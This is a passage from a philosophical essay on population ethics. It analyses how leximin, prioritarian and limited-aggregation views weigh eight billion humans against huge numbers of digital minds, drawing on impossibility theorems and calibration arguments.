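Leximin therefore protects humans only if they end up the worst off among those the choice affects. Anyone the choice doesn't affect makes no difference, because leximin, like prioritarianism, is separable. This condition can easily fail in a large digital population. If one of the digital minds in the standard case starts at 5 instead of 100, and rises to 5.1 while the others rise to 100.1, leximin favours the whole policy. Under prioritarianism with γ = 5, it took about 6.6 billion minds at level 5 to outweigh the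 humans.

### Raising γ towards leximin

For any one choice in which leximin ranks one outcome above the other, an Atkinson function gives the same ranking once γ is large enough. The case of the single digital mind shows how large γ may need to be. For different values of γ, the table gives the number of humans whose falls from 50 to 6 would exactly offset the digital mind's rise from 5 to 5.1.

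| γ | Humans whose losses match the digital mind's gain |
|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 59 million |
| 127 | 8.7 billion |

With γ = 5, one human's fall matters about six times as much as the digital mind's gain, so prioritarianism and leximin disagree sharply. They agree about all eight billion humans only when γ is above about 126.5. At that value, a gain at level 10 counts more than 10¹²⁶ times as much as the same gain at level 100.

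The γ we need also depends on how close together the levels are, even with only two people. Suppose a change lowers one person from 10 to 9.999 and raises another from 11 to 1,000. Leximin ranks the result as worse, but an Atkinson function does so only if γ is above about 56.

For a fixed population, the Atkinson rankings approach leximin as γ grows. But adding enough digital minds will make them outweigh the humans again at any given γ, as we saw from the break-even numbers.

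### Five conditions that conflict

*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, shows how little room there is for a compromise between the two. Such a compromise would never let tiny gains to the well off, however many, outweigh a large loss for someone badly off, but it also wouldn't let a trivial loss to the worst-off person block enormous gains for everybody else.

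Their theorem uses five conditions. Let x and y be outcomes with the same n individuals, and let xᵢ be individual i's welfare in x. The notation x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y, and x ≻ y means that x is better.

- Minimal aggregation: for some population size, one person's loss is acceptable if it is small enough and everybody else gains enough. In symbols, there is an n such that for every x there are amounts δ > ε > 0 for which y ≿ x whenever one individual loses at most ε in moving from x to y and each of the others gains at least δ.
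- Minimal non-aggregation: a large enough gain to a badly off person makes up for a small enough loss to each of the best off, however many of them there are. In symbols, there are levels p < r and amounts a > c > 0 such that, for every n, x ≿ y whenever someone who is worst off in y, with yᵢ ≤ p, gains at least a in moving to x, and the only others whose welfare changes are best off in both outcomes, have yⱼ ≥ r, and lose at most c.
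- Replication invariance: copying everybody the same number of times doesn't change the ranking. In symbols, x ≿ y exactly when k∗x ≿ k∗y, where k∗x contains k copies of each individual in x.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody is better off in x, then x is better. In symbols, if xᵢ > yᵢ for every i, then x ≻ y.
- Pigou–Dalton: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, doesn't make things worse. In symbols, x ≿ y if yᵢ − t = xᵢ ≥ xⱼ = yⱼ + t for some t > 0 and everybody else's welfare is the same.

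No transitive ranking meets all five conditions. The proof builds a chain of changes that are each acceptable but together leave everybody worse off. The example below applies it to humans and digital minds, using illustrative numbers.

Suppose that raising a worst-off human by 5 units makes up for any number of digital minds above level 60 losing 0.1 each. Suppose also that in a population of one human and four digital minds, it is acceptable for the human to fall from 10 to 9 so that the digital minds can rise from 70 to 100.

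1. Copy this population 2,000 times. By replication invariance, it is acceptable for 2,000 humans to fall from 10 to 9 so that 8,000 digital minds can rise from 70 to 100.
2. Starting from there, raise one human by 5 and lower every digital mind by 0.1, which minimal non-aggregation allows.
3. Share that human's 5 units equally among all 2,000 humans, which Pigou–Dalton allows. Each human is now at 9.0025.
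4. Do steps 2 and 3 another 300 times. The humans are now at about 9.75 and the digital minds at 69.9.

No step made things worse, so transitivity implies that the final outcome is at least as good as the original. But everybody is worse off than at the start, when the humans were at 10 and the digital minds at 70, so weak Pareto implies that the final outcome is worse.

With these numbers, ten thousand individuals are enough to produce a contradiction. If we make the human's loss smaller or the digital minds' gains larger, we need more copies, but we can always produce one. Allowing aggregation only when the loss is trivial therefore doesn't solve the problem.

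Fleurbaey and Tungodden conclude that anyone who accepts replication invariance and refuses to let tiny gains to the well off outweigh a large loss to the worst off must accept maximin. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst off, and leximin is a version of it that also breaks ties. The refusal has to apply at every level of welfare, since a rule could otherwise give absolute priority only to people below a poverty line. Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves a similar result for leximin itself. Under his stronger condition, for a gain of any size to one person, there is some smaller loss that we should accept for each of any number of people who would still be better off than her. If we also accept impartiality, replication invariance and the principle that a gain to anyone is good when nobody loses, leximin is the only possible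 ranking of outcomes with the same number of people.

A prioritarian sum meets every condition except minimal non-aggregation, which it fails because there is always a break-even number. Leximin fails only minimal aggregation. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conditions still contradict each other even if priority applies only between people in abject poverty and the super-affluent, only to gains above some minimum size, and only while the person who gains stays below average.

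Few people seem willing to give up either side. Sakamoto cites economic experiments as support for balancing the interests of minorities and majorities. In a questionnaire about incomes, most participants rejected both extremes. They were willing to take £1 from each of many people on £50,000 to help one person on £10,000, but also to take £1 from one person so that many others could gain £100 each. It was less clear how many others would have to gain, and in more than a fifth of cases the answer was one. These answers are weak evidence about welfare, because several participants explained them by saying that a pound matters little to someone who is well off. But they do suggest that people who aren't theorists feel the conflict too.

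### Comparing complaints one at a time

One way out is to compare individuals in pairs instead of adding up their gains. Fleurbaey and colleagues examine a model of this kind that they trace to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon. A person's complaint against an outcome is how much less moral value her welfare has there than in the alternative, as measured by a priority function. The better outcome is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. If the largest complaints are equal, we compare the next largest, and so on.

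In the standard case with a logarithmic function, each human has a complaint of about 1.61 against the policy, while each digital mind has a complaint of about 0.001 against leaving things alone, so the policy is worse however many digital minds there are. The humans are also protected in the case where leximin gives such a bad result. A human who would fall from 50 to 6 has a complaint of 2.12, about a hundred times the complaint of the digital mind that would otherwise stay at 5.

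Ignoring numbers can also hurt the humans, though. If a single digital mind could rise from 100 to 501, its complaint against missing that gain would be slightly larger than the complaint of a human who falls from 50 to 10. It would then defeat all eight billion humans. Under a logarithmic prioritarian sum, one digital mind could outweigh them only by reaching a level with billions of digits. The model stops a huge population of small claimants from swamping the humans, but makes them much more vulnerable to Nozick's monster. (As before, a bounded function such as w/(w + 50) would protect them from a mind that starts at 100.)

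The model also violates acyclicity, the principle that a chain of improvements can't end in an outcome worse than the one it started from. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this with a square-root function and the outcomes A = (1, 1, 15), B = (1, 0, 17) and C = (0, 0, 25) for three people.

- A is better than B, because the third person's complaint against A is 0.25 and the second person's complaint against B is 1.
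- B is better than C, because the third person's complaint against B is 0.88 and the first person's complaint against C is 1.
- C is better than A, because the largest complaint against C is 1 and the third person's complaint against A is 1.13.

Each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others, so if all three are available, whatever we choose will be worse than an alternative.

A variant avoids this by measuring each person's complaint relative to the best she could get under any available option, and permitting any option that minimises the largest complaint. If A, B and C are all available, the largest complaint is 1.13 against A and 1 against B or C. The next largest is 0.88 against B and 1 against C, so we should choose B. But if C is unavailable, we should choose A. The presence of C therefore makes B permissible, even though we should not choose C itself. Nebel objected to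 the same kind of dependence when the lowest available level set the zero of the scale.

This variant violates Alpha, the principle that a permissible option stays permissible when we remove some of its rivals. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about Alpha. Two of them accept it, which brings the impossibility back in a new form, and the third rejects it. Some ordinary-looking views about permissibility also violate Alpha, such as the view that an option is permissible if it is at least average among those available. The practical worry about violating Alpha is that, in a conflict over resources between humans and digital minds, somebody could change the verdict by proposing a plan that nobody wants.

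### Letting population size change the verdict

A view can drop replication invariance and still rank outcomes consistently, as the rank-discounted views do. Suppose, for example, that each person's welfare counts twice as much as the next better-off person's, and the best-off person's welfare counts once. Then (3, 10) scores 16 and (5, 5) scores 15, so the unequal outcome is better. If we copy both populations once, (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66 and (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75, so the equal outcome is better.

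Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling and doubt that dropping it is a promising way out of the dilemma, but they suggest a rationale for doing so. A given degree of inequality might be more alarming in a large population, because more people suffer from being at the bottom. Asheim and Zuber are more willing to drop the condition, and prove that any ranking in their broad family of rank-weighted sums must violate it to meet both aggregation conditions.

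Sakamoto thinks rank discounting gives the worst off too much priority. In his example, a million people are at welfare level 100, the priority function is the square root, and each person counts about 1% less than the next worse-off person. Rank discounting then implies that leaving everyone at 100 is better than letting one person fall to 90 so that 999,000 others can rise to 300. Minimal aggregation doesn't rule this out, because it only has to hold for one population size. Sakamoto therefore proposes two stronger conditions, one about a fixed number of people who gain and one about a fixed proportion of the population.

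The condition with a fixed number says that some particular number of large enough gains always makes up for one small enough loss. It conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even if we give up replication invariance and Pigou–Dalton. Suppose there are 30 humans at 10 and 180,000 digital minds at 100. As before, a gain of 5 to one of the worst-off humans makes up for a loss of 0.1 to every digital mind. Suppose also that a loss of 1 to one human is acceptable if 1,000 digital minds gain 2 each.

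If we raise the humans one at a time, they all reach 15 and the digital minds drop to 97. Then we lower each human by 1 six times, each time giving 2 units apiece to a different thousand digital minds. This takes 180 steps, so every digital mind gains exactly once. The humans end at 9 and the digital minds at 99, so everybody is worse off than at the start.

So a view that protects humans from any number of tiny gains can't also hold that some fixed number of larger gains is always enough to justify a small human loss. The required number has to be able to grow with the population. Sakamoto's other condition allows this by asking instead for large gains to a fixed proportion of everybody, and he gives a ranking that meets both this condition and minimal non-aggregation. It scores an outcome by

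λ × (sum of w − θ over everybody below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare of everybody),

where w is an individual's welfare, θ is a poverty line, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that can change with the size of the population.

To apply this to the standard case, let θ be 20 and λ be 0.02. One human who falls from 50 to 10 ends up 10 units below the line, which lowers the score by 0.2. If every digital mind gains 0.1, average welfare rises by at most 0.1, which adds less than 0.1 to the score. A single human's fall therefore outweighs these gains, however many digital minds receive them.

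The humans are protected only against falling below the poverty line. If they fell from 100 to 60, only average welfare would matter, and 400 digital minds per human would be enough to outweigh them, as under utilitarianism. The protection can also work against the humans when the digital minds are poor. If the digital minds rose from 5 to 5.1, only about 800 billion of them would be enough to justify lowering the humans to 10, because gains and losses below the line are added together.

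Under the formula, whether a change is an improvement can also depend on how many people it leaves unaffected. Suppose that one human falls from 50 to 10 so that a thousand digital minds can gain 1,000 units each. If nobody else exists, average welfare rises by almost 1,000 and the change is an improvement. If there are also ten million people whom the change doesn't affect, average welfare rises by only about 0.1 and the change makes things worse.

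Sakamoto raises another problem with his own formula. With a poverty line of 0 and a λ of 0.2, the formula implies that it would be better for one person to fall from 0 to −100 if everybody else rose from 100 to 200. It stops tiny gains to others from outweighing losses to the badly off, but it doesn't stop large gains from doing so. He suggests replacing average welfare with the average of a bounded function of welfare, but admits that large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

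Another way to keep both replication invariance and a consistent ranking is to limit aggregation to people below a poverty line. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe such a rule, a form of prioritarianism with a lexical threshold. It has the same drawback as before, since a slight gain to one person just below the line would justify bringing everybody above it down to the line.

### Counting only claims of comparable size

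The remaining proposal is to add up some claims and ignore others. Scanlon gives the best-known case for doing so. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching.

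Whereas leximin's verdict depends on who is worst off, this one depends on how much more is at stake for Jones than for any one viewer. Limited aggregation turns this into the rule that a small claim counts against a larger one only if the two are comparable in size. We then add up the claims that count. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim has to be at least a tenth as large as the one it competes with. The humans in the standard case are then safe from any number of digital minds, since 0.1 is far less than a tenth of 40. They are also safe from the digital mind at 5, because it gains only 0.1 while each of them loses 44.

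A sharp cut-off leads to sharp changes. If each digital mind gained 3.9 units, no number of them could outweigh the humans. If each gained 4, about 80 billion would match the human loss. (These figures ignore any extra weight for the worse off, which would raise the number but not remove the jump.)

Trouble also arises when there are more than two groups. Suppose that we can do only one of three things:

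- spare eight billion humans a loss of 40 units each
- give 80 billion digital minds 8 units each
- give ten trillion other digital minds 0.8 units each

The gains of 8 are a fifth as large as the humans' losses, so they count, and they add up to twice the humans' total loss. So giving 8 units to the 80 billion is better than sparing the humans. The gains of 0.8 count against the gains of 8 and add up to far more, so helping the ten trillion is better still. But the gains of 0.8 are only a fiftieth as large as the humans' losses, too small to count against them. Sparing the humans is therefore better than helping the ten trillion, which makes the ranking circular.

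We could avoid the circle by comparing every claim with the largest claim at stake. The gains of 0.8 would then not count, and we should help the 80 billion. But if sparing the humans were no longer possible, the smaller gains would count again and we should help the ten trillion. Limited aggregation must therefore violate either acyclicity or Alpha, just as the two versions of the complaint model did.

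It also matters what we treat as a single choice. Suppose each of 400 policies lowers a different 20 million humans from 50 to 10 and raises every digital mind by 0.1. If we consider the policies one at a time, we should reject them all, because a gain of 0.1 doesn't count against a loss of 40. But together they lower every human by 40 and raise every digital mind by 40. The claims are then equal in size, so enough digital minds would outweigh the humans.

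Leximin and prioritarian sums don't have this problem, because anyone who uses either view to reject each of the 400 policies must also reject the package. Under limited aggregation, judging the policies separately makes the humans' protection depend on how the package is divided into policies, while judging them together lets a long series of small gains remove that protection.

van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, considers whether Scanlon's own theory can accommodate limits of this kind. That theory is a form of contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He develops a version of limited aggregation that matches competing claims against each other in sequence. It supports freeing Jones, but he thinks that any view of this type works only when there are at most two groups of claimants. This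 is a serious restriction for a world of humans and digital minds, whose gains and losses would come in many different sizes.

Joe Horton has also argued that views which aggregate only some claims face a fatal dilemma. Van Gils replies that it need not be fatal, and offers contractualists a prioritarian way to escape it. He himself prefers a mixture of several values that can handle any number of groups. This mixture doesn't limit aggregation, so it can't justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones. He recommends accepting this, because he puts more weight on having a theory that we can apply than on keeping the original intuition. But that intuition was the whole reason limited aggregation seemed to help the humans in the standard case.

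## What mild priority at small stakes implies at large stakes

Few of us can say confidently how many digital minds should outweigh eight billion humans. It is easier to judge a choice between two people whose lives are almost equally good. Parfit told prioritarians to use their judgement, so they might hope to settle the easy cases first and then work up to the hard ones. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, show that mild judgements about the easy cases determine a great deal about the hard ones, often in ways that are difficult to accept. They adapted a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that anyone who maximises expected utility and is moderately cautious with small sums of money must be absurdly cautious with larger ones.

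### How a small preference fixes the curve

Suppose Ann and Bob are both at welfare level w, and we could lower Ann by 0.5 in order to raise Bob by 1. Nebel and Stefánsson invite readers to think of a unit as a year of very happy life, so Ann would lose six months and Bob would gain a year. A prioritarian might prefer to leave them equal, whatever w is. Her priority function g then has to flatten very quickly:

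1. Since she prefers equality at level 101, Bob's rise to 102 must add less moral value than Ann's fall to 100.5 removes. In symbols, g(102) − g(101) < g(101) − g(100.5).
2. Since g never gets steeper, the half unit from 100.5 to 101 is worth at most half as much as the whole unit from 100 to 101.
3. So the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than half as much as the unit from 100 to 101.
4. The same reasoning works at every other level, so each further unit is worth less than half the unit before it.

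By level 149, one more unit is worth less than a 500-trillionth of the unit from 100 to 101. Because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1 however many terms are added, all the welfare anyone could gain above 100 is worth less than the unit from 99 to 100. So if Ann would lose one unit, no gain to Bob could make up for it.

Separability extends this to groups of any size. If the outcome is worse when Ann loses one unit so that Bob can gain a billion, it is also worse when each person in half of any population loses one unit so that everyone in the other half can gain a billion.

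That preference was fairly strong, since it gave up half a unit of total welfare for the sake of equality. Nebel and Stefánsson's milder example lowers Ann by 0.9 and still raises Bob by 1, so a prioritarian who refuses gives up only a tenth of a unit. Each further unit must now be worth less than 0.9 of the unit before it. If v is the value of the unit just below w, everything above w is worth less than

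v × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9v,

while the eight units just below w are worth more than

v × (1 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9² + … + 1/0.9⁷) ≈ 11.9v.

So an 8-unit loss to half of a population outweighs any gain to the other half. Nebel and Stefánsson find this implausibly extreme, because w can be so high that people who lose 8 units still have wonderful lives.

The argument only requires that g rises and never gets steeper, so it also covers views on which priority stops once people have enough. On these views g is a straight line above that level, so they can't have the preference at every level.

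### The bound for the standard case

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the break-even number. Suppose a prioritarian has the 0.9 preference at every level, and let v now be the value of the unit from 49 to 50. A human who falls from 50 to 10 loses forty units, each worth more than 1/0.9 times the unit above it. Together they are worth more than

v × (1 + 1/0.9 + … + 1/0.9³⁹) ≈ 600v.

The unit from 99 to 100 comes fifty steps after the unit from 49 to 50, so it is worth less than 0.9⁵⁰ × v, or about 0.00515v. A digital mind that rises from 100 to 100.1 gains a tenth of a unit at an even higher level, which is worth less than 0.000515v. It therefore takes more than 1.16 million digital minds (600 ÷ 0.000515) to outweigh one human. For eight billion humans, the break-even number is above 9 × 10¹⁵, or 9,000 trillion, compared with 3.2 trillion under utilitarianism.

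This bound holds whichever family of functions she uses. For a Kolm–Pollak function, the 0.9 preference requires β to be just above 0.111, which gives a break-even number of about 16,000 trillion. The bound is a little lower because it must also hold for every other curve with the same preference.

The next table varies how much Ann loses when Bob gains 1. The middle column, from Nebel and Stefánsson's results, shows a loss to half of a population that no gain to the other half can outweigh. The last column repeats the calculation for the standard case.

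| Ann's loss in the trade-off she refuses | Loss that outweighs any gain | Break-even number is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 75 | 6.4 trillion |
| 0.95 | 15 | 130 trillion |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9,000 trillion |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 × 10²² |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 × 10³⁷ |

A prioritarian can protect the humans without starting from an extreme view, since refusing to sacrifice 0.9 of a unit for 1 sounds moderate. But the same preference applies when everyone involved is human. If everyone lives at 50, it forbids lowering half of humanity to 42 to raise the other half to any level, even a million.

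The size of the stakes matters as well as the ratio between loss and gain. Refusing to lower Ann by 0.99 so that Bob can gain 1 guarantees a break-even number only about twice the utilitarian one. Refusing to lower her by 0.099 so that Bob can gain 0.1 keeps the same ratio but guarantees a break-even number of more than 6,600 trillion, because the value of extra welfare must then fall by at least 1% with every tenth of a unit, or almost 10% per unit. Each of these smaller refusals forgoes only a thousandth of a unit of total welfare.

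### Percentages of welfare

Welfare has no natural unit, so 0.9 might sound small and a million large only because of the numbers we have chosen. Nebel and Stefánsson answer this objection with a second theorem, which uses percentages. It assumes that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same factor never changes which outcome is better. Atkinson functions satisfy this assumption, so for them a preference stated in percentages at one welfare level holds at every level.

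Suppose a prioritarian who accepts this assumption would refuse, at just one level, to make Ann 0.5% worse off in order to make Bob 1% better off. Then at every level, she must also refuse to make half of a population 2% worse off, however much the other half would gain. If she would refuse only when Ann loses at least 0.9%, an 8% loss to one half still outweighs any gain to the other.

Under an Atkinson function with γ above 1, some losses are so large that no gain to another person who started equally well off can make up for them. This happens when someone's welfare falls to a fraction x of its original level and x^(1−γ) is at least 2.

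| γ | Smallest loss she refuses for a 1% gain to an equal | Loss that no gain to an equal can outweigh | Break-even number in the standard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 50% | 64 trillion |
| 3 | 0.97% | 29% | 385 trillion |
| 5 | 0.95% | 16% | 20,000 trillion |
| 10 | 0.91% | 7% | 9 × 10²⁰ |

With γ = 5, lowering half of humanity by 16%, from 50 to 42, is again too much, whatever the other half would gain. Refusing a 0.9% loss requires a γ of about 11, which would protect the humans in the standard case from about 10²² digital minds.

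Nebel and Stefánsson find only some of the results in their percentage table even remotely plausible, namely those that follow from the preference with a 0.99% loss. An Atkinson function can have that preference with a γ barely above 1, and the humans are then protected against only about 13 trillion digital minds. Even these results make Nebel and Stefánsson uncomfortable, because refusing a 0.95% loss seems no less reasonable, and because losing most of her welfare makes little difference to Ann if her life is barely worth living, while Bob might gain a wonderful life.

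All the functions in this table have an upper limit, and an Atkinson prioritarian could appeal to that limit to explain why enormous gains count for so little. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that the extreme part is how small a loss can outweigh an unlimited gain. I think they are right. A function with an upper limit could still let large enough gains outweigh almost any loss short of destitution, so having a limit doesn't justify having one this low.

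A different response is to let inequality aversion change with the level of welfare. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies two conditions that allow this. Under "Decreasing Inequality Aversion", an unequal outcome that is better than an equal one stays better when we multiply everybody's welfare by the same number above 1. Under "Increasing Inequality Aversion", it stays better when that number is below 1. On the decreasing version, someone can refuse a 0.9% loss to Ann at level 10 and accept it at level 1,000, so one judgement no longer commits them at every level. But the theorem about absolute amounts still applies over any range where they have the absolute preference, and for the standard case that range only has to run from 11 to 99.

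One could also distrust all intuitions about quantities of welfare, whether in units or in percentages. Nebel and Stefánsson point out that prioritarians would then have no way to choose between utilitarianism, leximin and everything in between. We would also have no reason to prefer a function that protects humans from being outweighed by 9,000 trillion digital minds to one that protects them from being outweighed by 13 trillion.

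### Accepting the verdicts about large stakes

A prioritarian can keep her preference at every level and accept the implications. The humans then keep all the protection in the first table, and she can say that priority for the worse off is more demanding than she had thought. She might add that nobody can really grasp a gain of a million units, so our intuition that such gains must matter more is unreliable. That suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to intuitions about trillions of digital minds, including the intuition that they should not outweigh us.

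Nebel and Stefánsson ask why someone comfortable with such strong priority would not accept leximin. She can answer with the earlier case of the single digital mind at level 5. Leximin puts that mind's tiny gain ahead of eight billion human losses, whereas under the Kolm–Pollak function with β = 0.111, a single human's loss counts about eighty times as much as the gain. So a view can forbid imposing 8-unit losses for the sake of unlimited gains and still be very far from leximin in other cases.

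This view has troubling implications even for choices that have nothing to do with AI. On this view, a medical advance that gave half the world another thousand very happy years would make things worse overall if it shortened everyone else's lives by eight years. Someone who adopted the view to protect humans from digital minds would also have to oppose this kind of trade-off between humans.

### Giving up the small-stakes preference

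A prioritarian could instead decide that refusing the original trade-off was unreasonable. Taking 0.9 of a unit from one person to give 1 to somebody equally well off increases total welfare, and we may dislike it because we generalise too far from real inequalities, which involve much larger differences. Nebel and Stefánsson suggest this explanation without relying on it. If the small-stakes preference is unreasonable, they would bet on utilitarianism.

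If she accepts the trade-off, she can still use a Kolm–Pollak function with β a little below 0.111, but the break-even number will be close to 16,000 trillion, so her large-stakes verdicts will be nearly as extreme as before. To avoid such extreme verdicts, she has to give up much milder preferences too. If she would let Ann lose 0.99 so that Bob could gain 1, β has to be below about 0.01, and about 6.5 trillion digital minds can outweigh the humans.

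Giving up aversion to inequality would also go against what many people report. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) found that 87% of participants were averse to inequality across society.

Utilitarians have a related difficulty. They often say that unequal wealth is bad because each extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare, and the same arithmetic applies to dollars. Suppose that, for this reason alone, a utilitarian would refuse to take $500 from one person and give $1,000 to another who is equally rich, at any level of wealth up to $100,000. Nebel and Stefánsson show that she must then prefer two people with $75,000 each to one with $67,000 and one with $17 trillion. So a utilitarian who objects to small inequalities in wealth needs another explanation, such as envy.

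### Keeping the preference only at low levels

Prioritarians favor the worse off because of how badly off they are, so the most natural response may be to keep the preference only up to some level of welfare. Ann has a weaker claim to priority if her life is already superb.

Nebel and Stefánsson anticipate this and show that a high limit doesn't help much. If, at every level up to 100, a prioritarian refuses to lower Ann by 0.75 and raise Bob by 1, she must prefer a population in which everyone lives at 75 to one in which half live at 55 and half at 1.67 million. Above 100, the value of each further unit no longer has to fall, but it can't rise, because g never gets steeper. By 100, it has already fallen so far that it takes more than a million units to make up for a loss of 20.

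A lower limit gives more reasonable results but less protection. The table shows what the 0.9 preference guarantees if it stops at different levels.

| Preference holds up to | Break-even number is above | Everyone at 50 is better than half at 30 and half at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 trillion | Anything up to 70 |
| 50 | 53 trillion | Anything up to about 120 |
| 75 | 740 trillion | Anything up to about 950 |
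| 100 | 9,000 trillion | Anything up to about 12,000 |
| Every level | 9,000 trillion | Any level |

If the preference stops at 100, the bound doesn't change, since digital minds in the standard case start at 100. The view also becomes slightly less extreme, because unlimited gains to half of humanity can now justify a 20-unit loss to the rest. If the preference stops at 50, the results for humans look quite sensible, but the guaranteed break-even number is below the 64 trillion we get with γ = 2. If it stops at 20, the preference guarantees little more than utilitarianism does.

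These are only minimum figures, and a prioritarian can get more protection from a function that is much more concave at very low levels, such as an Atkinson function. With γ = 5, she has the 0.9 preference only below about level 45, yet the break-even number is 20,000 trillion. The drawback, as before, is that this function gives overwhelming priority to digital minds at level 5.

### The same problem for weights based on rank

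Rank-weighted views seem to avoid the dilemma. If Ann and Bob are the only people and Ann is worse off, refusing to take 0.5 from her to give Bob 1 means that her weight is more than twice his. We should then also refuse to take 10 from Ann to give Bob 20, which is hardly extreme. Bob's weight doesn't keep falling as he gains more, because it depends only on his rank.

The weights keep falling as we move up a ranking of people from worst off to best off. Suppose there are 10,000 people. For any two neighbours in the ranking, there is at least some situation where we would rather leave both at the same level than lower one by 0.9 and raise the other by 1, when this doesn't change anyone else's place. Each person's weight must then be less than 0.9 times the weight of the person just below, so someone 5,000 places further up has less than 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. Nebel and Stefánsson calculate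 that it is therefore better for all 10,000 to be at the same level, whatever that level is, than for 5,000 to be 2 units lower and the other 5,000 to be 1.23 × 10²²⁹ units higher.

Limiting the preference to the worst-off tenth doesn't solve this. A loss of 2 to the bottom thousand still outweighs a gain of about 10⁴³ to each of the other nine thousand. If the preference holds only among the worst-off ten thousand in a population of a billion, the outweighed gain is even larger, at 6.76 × 10⁴⁴⁹.

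A rank-weighted view can avoid this implication by giving people in adjacent ranks almost equal weights. Under the standard Gini rule, the best-off person gets a weight of 1, the next 3, then 5 and so on, so the 0.9 preference holds only among the very best off. Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to care more about inequality between the two best-off people than between people in adjacent ranks lower down.

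The rank discount that protected the humans from any number of digital minds avoids the problem in the same way. Each person counted only about a third of a trillionth less than the next worse-off person, so the view favours taking 0.9 from someone to give 1 to her neighbour. If half of humanity fell from 50 to 42, a gain of slightly more than 8 units for each person in the other half would outweigh the loss. The view therefore protects humans completely in the standard case without forbidding large gains to half of humanity at the other half's expense, though it still has its earlier problems with smaller groups and with digital minds ranked below the humans.

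Some egalitarian views depend on the whole distribution in a more complicated way. One, from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, takes average welfare and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the levels are. Suppose Ann and Bob are at w, while Cat and Dan are at w + 100. If, on this view, leaving them there is better than raising Ann by 1 and lowering Bob by 0.99, then it is also better for all four to be at w than for two to be at w − 1 and two at w + 1,000,000. The spread in the first case is already large, so inequality between Ann and Bob hardly changes it, and the view can rule out that inequality only by giving spread enormous weight. Nebel and Stefánsson have not proved that every such view fails, and they still hope someone will find one that works.

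Large populations make that harder. Tarsney and Thomas proved that some egalitarian views behave like prioritarian ones when enough people are unaffected, so the original theorem would then apply to those egalitarian views. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2024) uses the size of the background population in a similar argument about creating new people. It examines two views on which the value of adding lives varies with how many people exist. Given a weak assumption about when adding good lives is acceptable, and plausible estimates of how many people ever live and how well, both views become almost the same as adding up total welfare.

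## Reasons for and against strong concavity

A γ large enough to protect the humans also applies when no digital minds are involved, so we can test it on a choice between people. Suppose we can either raise one person from welfare level 10 to 11, or raise a group of other people from 100 to any higher level. With γ = 5, the priority function is −1/(4w⁴). The first option adds (1/10⁴ − 1/11⁴)/4, or about 0.0000079, to the moral score. Raising one person from 100 adds less than 1/(4 × 100⁴), or 0.0000000025, no matter how high the new level is. Raising one person from 10 to 11 therefore outweighs raising about 3,170 people from 100 to any higher level.

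This is easier to picture if a unit is a year of very happy life, as Nebel and Stefánsson suggested. One more year for a child who would otherwise die at 10 would then outweigh another thousand years for each of 3,170 people who have already had a hundred. Most of us would give the child some priority, but perhaps not enough to outweigh more than three million happy years. With γ = 5, even about two more hours for her would outweigh unlimited gains for one of the others, and with γ = 10, a few hundredths of a second would.

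The answer is more believable with γ = 2. The child's year adds 0.0091, and unlimited gains for one of the others can add almost 0.01, so raising a single person from 100 to anything above 1,100 outweighs the child's year. But at this γ, 64 trillion digital minds can outweigh the humans in the standard case. Preventing a quadrillion digital minds from outweighing them takes a γ of about 3.5, and at that value the child's year outweighs unlimited gains for 67 people. Someone who wants a γ this high needs a reason to accept such results other than wanting to protect humans.

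### What people choose in surveys

Economists have tried to measure how much people would give up for equality, often with Arthur Okun's leaky bucket. Respondents imagine carrying money from a rich person to a poor one in a bucket that leaks, and decide how much leakage they would tolerate. We can describe their answers by applying an Atkinson function to income instead of welfare. I'll call its exponent ε to distinguish it from γ. A small transfer from someone with r times the recipient's income is then worth making if the fraction that arrives is more than r^(−ε). If the rich person has twice as much income, someone with ε = 1 tolerates a leak of up to 50%, and someone with ε = 5 tolerates up to about 97%.

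Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked students in Australia and Israel leaky-bucket questions. Their estimates of inequality aversion were substantially lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or study taxation. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the design forced the students to behave as if they favoured inequality. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007) used a representative survey with questions about the actual economy, and found that the estimates "depend dramatically on the framing of the question". So these studies don't support a large γ, but they don't give a stable small estimate either.

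Surveys about health produce much higher values of ε. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, analysed online answers from 244 people. The questions started from a healthy life expectancy of about 62 years for the poorest fifth of people in England and about 74 for the richest fifth. Respondents chose between two programmes seven times. Programme A always gave the rich seven more years and the poor three. Programme B always gave the rich three more years, but gave the poor eight in the first choice and fewer in each later one. The point at which a respondent switched from B to A determined her ε.

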